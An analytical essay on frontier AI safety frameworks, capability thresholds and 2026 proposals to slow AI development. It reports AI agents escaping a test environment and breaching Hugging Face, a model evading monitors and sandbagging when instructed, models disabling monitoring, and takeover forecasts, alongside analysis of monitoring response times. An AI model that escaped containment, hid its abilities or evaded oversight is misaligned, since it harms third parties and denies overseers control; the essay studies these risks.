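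Three areas met all five conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. For each, OpenAI set two capability thresholds, levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase an existing danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

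None of the five conditions sets a minimum probability. The only requirement about likelihood is a plausible route to the harm, so developers can use the conditions to select risks for attention but not to decide how much to spend on each.

The "net new" condition depends heavily on its baseline. If each model could be slightly riskier than the one before, ten models that each added 10% would together multiply the risk by about 2.6. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google, calls this "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It also notes that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's framework gives 2021 as an example of a baseline, but lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with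 less protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and publicly acknowledge the change, and it would have to remain more protective than the rival.

### Harms that people can correct later

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the criteria as a way to choose which capabilities to "prepare in advance" for. This explains the fifth condition, that a harm be either sudden or irreparable. If a harm builds up slowly and people can repair it, a developer can watch for it after release and correct it as it arises. A harm that is gradual but irreparable, or sudden but repairable, still meets the condition.

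| | People can repair the harm | People cannot repair the harm |
|---|---|---|
| People feel it immediately | Meets the condition | Meets the condition |
| It builds up gradually | Does not meet the condition | Meets the condition |

In terms of the regulator's example, the fifth condition roughly selects the risks for which w, the chance of harmless withdrawal, is low.

OpenAI says it based its criteria partly on Meta's. Meta's original framework dates from 3 February 2025, according to AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025). The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps "instantaneous or irremediable" as one of four criteria. Meta does not separately require a risk to be measurable, but it counts a risk as plausible only if it can define a scenario to simulate. Meta says that harms that unfold gradually or are "partially remediable" are still serious,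 and that it handles them through other safety processes.

Most harms can be partly remedied, so that wording could exclude many of them. A developer that applied it loosely could leave out a harm even if most of the damage was permanent.

The Frontier Model Forum lists "velocity and irreversibility" among four features that make a risk suitable for this kind of framework. It adds that such risks typically lack adequate warning signs, so developers may not have time to respond. That is often true, but a sudden harm can sometimes be foreseen years ahead. The impact of asteroid 2024 YR4 would have been instantaneous, yet astronomers had almost eight years' notice. CFCs did their damage gradually, and governments had feasible ways to end their production, so the ozone problem might not have met the fifth condition, even though delay did so much harm.

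The European Union's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI treats speed and reversibility more flexibly. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers must list possible large-scale risks by considering several factors, including whether a harm could develop faster than people can mitigate it and whether the damage would be difficult or impossible to reverse. A risk doesn't have to meet any particular one of these factors, so a gradual harm could still make the list because of its scale.

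The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires developers that define levels of risk to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. OpenAI's five criteria do not include such an estimate. Without one, a developer cannot work out the latest date it can start preparing.

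### Why persuasion fell outside

OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, included the risk that a model could become extremely good at changing people's minds. The 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems it raised needed society-wide solutions. The company would instead rely on rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on their use in political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

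In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, accepts that it can be reasonable to leave harms out of a preparedness framework if people can deal with them after they start, but he doubts that persuasion will remain one of those harms. He argues that people might be unable to undo the effects of a sufficiently persuasive model because it had persuaded them not to try. The model might even convince its testers that it was not very persuasive.

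OpenAI's criteria already cover Mowshowitz's objection. If persuasion could remove people's willingness to resist it, the harm would be irremediable and would meet OpenAI's fifth condition even if it spread slowly. The dispute is about whether a model could ever influence enough people, including the regulators and company staff who would have to intervene. Political propaganda usually faces rival campaigns, journalists and voters with firm opinions. Mowshowitz gives a reason to fear that these defences could fail, but no evidence of how close any model was to overcoming them.

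Other critics worried about less extreme harms. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, as saying that persuasion by AI could be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems came close to posing it.

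In Goldman and Kahn's article, the best argument for the exclusion comes from an anonymous AI safety researcher who did not work for OpenAI. He said persuasion is hard to test before release and is more amorphous and ambivalent than help with a chemical attack or a cyberattack. The article also mentions research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. Persuasion can therefore do good or harm depending on its use, and a test score alone would not show which to expect.

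This is a fair reason not to set a threshold that automatically stops a release, but a weaker reason to stop testing, because a developer that relies on catching misuse later still needs to know how much damage a campaign could do before anyone notices it. OpenAI said it would continue to study its models' persuasive abilities outside the framework.

OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The framework explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers smaller harms than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from one incident. One of its four categories is harmful manipulation, including influence operations and interference in elections.

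In its new document, OpenAI recognises manipulation as a risk but calls its approach to it "exploratory". It sets three levels of risk for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation, so no level of persuasive ability would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI still believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

### Risks that nobody can measure yet

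Requiring a risk to be measurable helps people tell whether a model has reached a threshold, and leaves a company less room to argue about it. But the requirement can also exclude some of the risks that would give the least warning, because researchers who have no good test for a dangerous ability are also unlikely to anticipate it.

OpenAI deals with this partly through what it calls Research Categories. These cover risks that do not yet meet all five conditions but could still lead to severe harm:

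| Research Category | Main concern | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | A model carries out a long series of harmful actions without human direction | Examine the danger of misalignment if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked area |
| Sandbagging | A model performs differently in tests from how it performs in real use | Find ways to reveal its full ability, or assume a cautious upper limit |
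| Autonomous replication | A model survives, copies itself, gains resources and resists shutdown | Make this a tracked area |
| Undermining safeguards | A model deceives its overseers or sabotages protections | Show that the safeguards would still work |
| Nuclear and radiological | A model helps someone create a nuclear or radiological threat | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

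OpenAI promises to study these risks, develop tests for them and share summaries of its findings where feasible. This work could help it respond faster if one of the risks became urgent. But OpenAI has not set High or Critical thresholds for these risks, so it has not said how capable a model would have to be before OpenAI stopped a release or a training run. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should define thresholds now and judge qualitatively whether models meet them until it has better tests.

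Sandbagging differs from the other risks because it could make the warnings in every tracked area unreliable. If a model hid its ability to plan a cyberattack, OpenAI could measure its cyberattack skills carefully and still underestimate them. Assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's ability is sensible, but someone still has to guess how much the model is hiding.

Meta takes another approach to the risk that people lose control of an AI system. It says many of the resulting harms may be impossible to foresee, so it looks for failures of the controls themselves. One such failure is AI development moving so fast that new abilities appear before the company can evaluate them. Another is a model evading or disabling the systems that monitor it. These failures can occur before anyone is hurt, and a company can test for some of them without knowing exactly what harm would follow.

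Meta's highest risk level also covers some new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity the company cannot "adequately characterize or bound". Uncertainty can therefore be a reason to stop, which reduces the problem that some risks are hard to measure. But the rule applies only once Meta has noticed the risk and judged it to be catastrophic, and the company acknowledges that it may miss some threats.

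The EU code invokes the precautionary principle when scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. It asks developers to consider where current trends in research and adoption are leading. The Frontier Model Forum is more concerned about developers becoming "overly speculative", which it says they must avoid. Both concerns are reasonable, and inexpensive research into poorly understood risks addresses both better than ignoring those risks or halting development because of them.

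### Signs that come before the change, and signs that confirm it

OpenAI defines the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement by a leading indicator, which changes before the event it warns of, and a lagging indicator, which changes only after the event is under way. A model reaches the threshold if it meets either one.

The leading indicator is an AI agent that is better than humans at a research scientist's work. The lagging indicator is OpenAI producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that a similar improvement took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI's examples are the improvement from o1 to o3 for one generation and four weeks for the shorter time.

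At four weeks per generation, OpenAI would have produced four generations in the 16 weeks before it confirmed the acceleration. The same progress would have taken 80 weeks in 2024. The newer models might have shortened the time between generations further. Mowshowitz made a similar calculation and concluded that a response at that point would come far too late, although he added that he had been told the lagging indicator was only a backup.

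A backup is still useful because the leading indicator is much harder to judge. Research involves choosing problems, designing experiments and recognising mistakes, and a model could exceed human scientists at some of these tasks but not others. Managers could argue for months about whether it was "superhuman" overall. Early changes in the Atlantic circulation were similarly ambiguous, and clear ones left little time to act. The time between model generations is easier to measure.

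OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement is meant to give the company time to prepare for the Critical threshold. A model reaches High when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI says this would suggest self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By then, the company wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it would need at Critical.

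Reaching High is therefore a warning sign, and OpenAI has until Critical to prepare. The framework includes no estimate of how long that would be. In cybersecurity, it was about seven months from the first model OpenAI treated as High, in February 2026, to its first Critical model, on 1 September. If the necessary safeguards had taken a year to build, OpenAI would have had to start about five months before reaching High. The gap could be even shorter for self-improvement, because that capability speeds up the research that leads to the next threshold.

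### Acting when a developer cannot rule out the danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. Its policy required them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic said that it had clearly ruled out this ability in every earlier model but could no longer do so for Opus 4. It had not established that Opus 4 had the ability.

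The evidence included a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. This difference was substantial, but a better plan does not necessarily mean that a person could make the weapon. The protections included automated filters for dangerous biological content and more than 100 security measures to make the model harder to steal. In a research prototype earlier that year, similar filters increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24% and raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by less than half a percentage point.

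Anthropic said it would continue testing and might remove the protections if they proved unnecessary. It kept them for its next models, including Claude Opus 4.1. It apparently never settled whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it is impossible to say whether this was a false alarm. The precaution was still reasonable because it restricted a narrow set of uses and did not prevent the release.

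According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The framework explains that some tests are simpler than a real attack, so a model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but passing them does not show that a model could carry out the attack.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold, and that every model that has crossed it would pass the test. If the new model fails, OpenAI can rule out that it has crossed the threshold. If it passes, the probability that it has crossed depends on how often models below the threshold also pass.

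| Share of models below the threshold that pass | Chance that a model that passes has crossed it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 40% | 52% |
| 90% | 32% |

In the last row, passing the test hardly changes the estimate. As models improve, old tests become too easy, and a developer that does not replace them can rule out danger for very few new models. The trigger then works more as a permanent rule that every model needs strong protection than as a warning.

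This approach resembles the strong precautionary principle that Sunstein criticised, because the developer must act unless it can show that the model is below the threshold. But the developer usually only has to add safeguards, and can then release the model. A low probability of harm justifies safeguards whose burden is small compared with that harm, but not a very burdensome precaution such as abandoning a useful model.

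### The classification of Astra

OpenAI faced a more serious version of this choice with Astra, a model still in development. On 7 August 2026, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

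OpenAI acted on internal tests from the previous few days and the judgements of experts, without waiting to confirm the result. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring all uses in which the model could take actions, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it.

The precautions required more computing and delayed projects. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A significant number of projects were still on hold on 18 August, including some that the company had interrupted after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It is therefore hard to separate the effects of the Astra decision from those of the response to the breach.

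Further testing supported the decision. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious vulnerabilities made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, and found and used two previously unreported flaws.

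Experts tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra created a web page that could break out of the browser's protections and run commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

These results are strong evidence of unusual ability, although OpenAI ran the assessment itself and its published examples cover only a few systems. Whether they amount to "many" critical systems is partly a matter of judgement. In November OpenAI released another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* says researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. It also helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.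 These findings make it harder to dismiss the concern about Astra as an artefact of a few tests, though GPT-6 Cyber is more specialised than Astra.

OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release Astra on 3 September, with tighter limits on its advanced cyber abilities. In tests where users tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Other filters were meant to catch some of the remaining 8.5%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

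OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) weakened the case for relying on these safeguards by reporting that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, though better at respecting security limits. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it could underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI had not found Astra doing this on its own initiative. But if a model can hide its abilities, it is also harder to rule out that its successors have crossed a threshold.

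If OpenAI had waited until 1 September to tighten its controls, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model under weaker protection. A false alarm would have caused about three weeks of delay and required extra computing. That comparison favours acting early unless a serious accident or theft during those weeks was extremely unlikely.

### The rewrite that OpenAI promised

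The 2025 framework did not specify which safeguards would be adequate at the Critical threshold. OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified them, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused much of the work on Astra, but some training continued. It classified the model as Critical under the April 2025 version of the framework. Mowshowitz had warned in 2025 that precautions for Critical models, including pauses, needed to come before a model reached the threshold.

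On 18 August 2026 OpenAI promised to develop the framework further, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by mid-November. It still used the old scale to rate GPT-6 Cyber as Critical on 5 November.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It now believes it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. These measures apply earlier in development than pre-release tests, but they do not replace published thresholds that outsiders can use to check the company's decisions.

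OpenAI has also proposed that all leading developers prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. For the first threshold, they would have to show that they could monitor their systems well enough. Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, so such a rule could hold back a model even if that model performed better on every other safety test.

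## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development: is there still time to wait for evidence?

A company can tighten its own controls within days of a worrying test and relax them later. A law that binds every developer takes longer to pass and is harder to repeal, so legislators have to decide how much evidence they need before they begin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with advice from more than 100 independent experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

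The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentioned two arrangements that might ease the dilemma: specific precautions triggered by new evidence of a risk, and a requirement that developers provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. By autumn 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were going further, saying that development itself should be slower.

### How much evidence should a law require?

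Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads to the systematic neglect of some risks. They point out that defenders of the tobacco industry around 1965, and of fossil fuels around 1985, called for evidence-based policy to delay regulation. They propose making evidence-gathering the first aim of regulation, list 15 goals for doing so, and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the USA could all do much more.

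The historical examples show that a high standard of proof can serve an industry's interests, but not that everyone who asks for evidence is stalling. Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, is a prominent advocate of basing AI policy on evidence. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written for the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept evidence from simulations, tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with earlier technologies, as well as from observed harm.

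The two groups therefore agree that governments should make developers disclose more. They differ mainly in which mistake they fear most. Casper and his co-authors worry that the warning time will run out while officials wait for proof that nobody is collecting. Tying each restriction to good evidence is safer if bad laws are hard to reverse, but it works only if the evidence arrives before the latest start date.

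Disclosure rules impose little burden and are easy to repeal, so they need little evidence to justify them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, also recommends that policymakers set up reporting by leading developers. Reporting doesn't slow AI development, but it can help people recognise a danger sooner. Someone must still be able to respond in the time left.

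For rules that do restrict developers, Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggests treating early versions as rough drafts. He thinks research alone could take decades to produce a mature understanding of AI risks, so companies should try out imperfect commitments, find the problems and revise them often, as they do with their products. The Montreal Protocol worked partly because governments could revise it easily. But easy revision also lets companies weaken their commitments quickly.

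### Forty-six days of warning before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To see how much the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords and rebuild its servers, but nobody could undo the copying.

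OpenAI had several chances to notice what was coming. The dates below come from its own report of 26 August and from press accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Models under test reached the internet | An internal team noticed, but testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity by agents | On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop |
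| 9 July | First attempts to escape before the breach | The researchers running the test received no alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unidentified AI system | None until 18–19 July, when employees found clues in their logs |

The May date is from Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, and the July dates are from The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. The breach began 46 days after the first sign and 14 days after the June alert. Stopping an evaluation takes minutes, so OpenAI had weeks in which it could have intervened. OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

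Hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were. Agents had escaped from test environments before without attacking anyone, and an employee told TIME that the company always tried to patch the gaps. Still, the two possible mistakes in June were far from equally serious, because acting on a false alarm would only have delayed a test.

OpenAI reacted far more strongly after the breach. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results) on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models could use tools. In September, after another model reached the live internet during training, the company paused the training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed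 on 1 October.

### What the replay of the breach can show

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI believes such an alert would have given its staff enough time to interrupt the agents.

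Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, staff who receive a highest-priority alert have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. Added to the first 30 minutes, this means the response would come about an hour after the escape. The agents took more than 30 hours, so the response would have been in time even if the agents had moved thirty times as fast.

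That margin is encouraging but much less secure than it looks. The company ran the test itself, after the fact, and engineers who know how an incident unfolded can build a system that catches it. The test also used recordings, so the agents could not react to being monitored, as live agents might. The timings don't measure how often the system would interrupt harmless work, and staff who receive many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. The people who received the June alert did look into it, but they decided to carry on.

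A replay is even less informative about more capable systems. They might work faster, but the greater danger is that the first alert would come late or never. The Decoder reports that, according to Reuters, models had shut down monitoring systems during earlier tests. Astra was already harder to monitor than its predecessor, and OpenAI acknowledges that models get harder to track as they become more capable, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

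The September incident is better evidence because it happened during a real training run. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the model within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The response in July had taken about a week. But the model had reached the internet by the time the alert came. Monitoring made the response faster but did not restore the barrier that had failed, so it is enough only if a model cannot do irreversible harm in the first 18 minutes.

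### Why slow down in 2026 and not in 2023?

In September, two months after the breach, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI developers to improve their models more slowly. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave two reasons. AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a group of models could do when pursuing a goal nobody had given them.

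He argued that the July agents did little damage in the breach because their abilities were limited, and that more capable agents that behaved no better could cause a catastrophe. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The damage could keep growing as models improved.

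Counting from September 2026, this puts the danger between March and September 2027. It is one person's forecast, and he gives no calculation for it. There is better evidence that development is accelerating. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Faster progress makes an early date more plausible, but it doesn't show how capable agents must be to control the internet or how well its defenders would resist.

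In March 2023, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute had already asked developers to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. Amodei says a pause made little sense then, because nobody could have used the delay well. In his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the faults that researchers need to understand, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

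This is the same reasoning as in the regulator's example, where waiting is worthwhile only if q, the chance of learning something decisive, is large enough. Amodei believes q was near zero in 2023 and is much higher now. He may be right about research on the models themselves, but governments could also have used the time to write reporting rules and train inspectors, and companies could have built the monitoring that OpenAI lacked in July 2026. This work didn't require a dangerous model to study, and it would have shortened the response time today.

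His dates are also a problem for his own proposals. If a law takes a year to pass and come into force, one proposed in November 2026 would not apply until his 6-to-12-month period had ended. Only steps that companies or officials can take within weeks would be in time for a danger that close.

### Fourteen days, or ninety

Amodei proposed such a law on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still rejects a halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and because he expects AI to bring great benefits. His position therefore depends on the harm remaining preventable for some time and on developers recognising danger early enough to stop. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

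Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises five principles for regulation proposed by Anthropic's CEO. Developers would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The authorities could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

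Anthropic took some smaller steps on its own. It delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Safety research can go ahead during the wait.

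The wait is meant to keep AI systems from building their own successors faster than people can follow. A fixed wait has little effect while development is slow and a large effect once it is fast. The table assumes that work on each generation cannot begin until the wait ends.

| Time to develop a generation without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days | 270 days |
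| 60 days | 74 days | 150 days |
| 14 days | 28 days | 104 days |

A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations of models a year, however fast the research became. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26, so it would hardly limit a runaway process, though it would guarantee people a short period to examine each model. That period may be too short, since OpenAI needed 25 days to confirm Astra's Critical rating.

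Both waits would slow development less than the table suggests. A developer could keep working with its previous model while it waited. The proposed law also covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might make many small improvements, none of which counted as significant.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the voluntary offer is far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, and he considers even that an optimistic guess. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by only 84 days.

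By the same arithmetic, the proposed law's six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the part of the proposal that Anthropic has not adopted on its own. Häggström finds it morally indefensible that Anthropic has not done so, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world must take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

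### Stopping, or building the brakes first

Häggström compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He argues that slowing to 50 would not be safe and that the driver needs to stop, but he now thinks Amodei is offering to slow only to 85. The comparison rests on strong assumptions: that nobody can survive the fall, that the driver gets no warning of the edge, and that the driver can respond in time only by acting before seeing anything.

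If those assumptions are correct, waiting for evidence is a mistake at any speed of development. But unlike the driver in the fog, Anthropic has competitors. If it stopped alone, the dangerous model might arrive only slightly later. Supporters of a unilateral stop reply that it would also alert the public and pressure the rest of the industry. They call their position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in late 2026, while Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for it.

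OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators after Anthropic did, which is a little evidence that one company's example can influence another. But admitting evaluators is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead in a commercial race, so OpenAI's promise is only weak evidence that any company would copy a complete halt to development.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and formerly led safety work at the US government's AI agency, wants to slow AI development now for another reason. In a series of public lectures in 2026, he argued that developers and governments need time to build the security, institutions and risk management that would let them slow down later, when it matters most. He was speaking for himself, not the foundation.

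Christiano believes there is a high risk that AI systems will take control from people within three years, with some risk in the next 6 to 12 months. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thinks the chance would be roughly 50%. He acknowledges that these figures are weak, because nobody has a quantitative model or a set of similar past events, so one person might say 10% and another 90%. The loss would be so large that even 10% would justify a great deal of action, though a range that wide would make most other decisions impossible. It is harder to judge how much of the risk slowing down could remove.

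He treats a takeover as irreversible and thinks a halt would currently take too long to arrange. Suppose developers needed 18 months to work out how to agree on a halt and verify it, but the point of no return was 12 months away at the current speed. They would finish six months late. If they immediately slowed to two-thirds of the current speed, the point of no return would be 18 months away and they would finish just in time. They could then call a halt, though it might prove unnecessary.

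This is a better reason for a moderate slowdown than the hope of learning more, because it holds even if research doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. But it depends on people using the time for the preparations.

### Who would check, and who would hold the switch?

Several critics doubt that Anthropic's delays mean much. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it begins. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. Anthropic had already told prospective investors about the delay, which it described as "more than a month", in its share prospectus on 26 October.

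A false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk, which weakens the critic's case in one respect. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The remaining objection is about who controls the response. Outsiders could let a company judge its own progress and correct its mistakes afterwards if AI harms were easy to repair, but if the harms are irreversible, outsiders need to know beforehand whether a promised precaution exists.

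Independent evaluators inside the companies could provide this check, but only if they have enough access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz judges that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. He supports independent audits of risk reports but thinks a company could easily produce a report that satisfied the law without taking it seriously.

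Others distrust the government more than the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei says a lot about making AI behave well but nothing about the officials who would have the power to shut it down. He also expects rules for the leading developers to favour established firms that can afford many lawyers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure.

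Le Pogam argues that concentrated power over AI is the harm that would be hard to reverse, and that a quick response by the state is itself a danger. This is a serious objection, because a rule adopted in an emergency can last for decades. But it applies more to a broad power to stop development than to a waiting period with a fixed length and published reasons for extending it. It is also unclear how he would have a dangerous model stopped if its developer refused.

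OpenAI's proposal, published on the same day as Amodei's, relies on agreement among developers. It would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the plan doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements in reasoning.

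An agreement like this could take effect sooner than a law, which matters if there are only months to spare, but a company could leave it just as quickly. OpenAI gives the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). That pause lasted 11 days, and a voluntary agreement would have to survive much longer ones.

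OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further on the burden of proof, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. As with the strong precautionary principle, work would stop unless someone could make a case for continuing. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can yet make such a case as rigorously for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. How much the requirement would slow development therefore depends almost entirely on how weak an argument reviewers would accept.

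### The case for adapting instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question the assumption that there is little time before an irreversible loss. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. After a better model is invented, businesses and public bodies still have to find uses for it, test it and reorganise their work around it, and they move most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

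Narayanan and Kapoor expect most harms to be gradual and correctable, with long warning times and many institutions able to respond without a central decision. They therefore favour resilience, the ability to cope with harms that nobody has predicted. They would strengthen defences against cyberattacks, protect whistleblowers, collect reports of incidents and support research that reduces uncertainty. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because this would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points of control.

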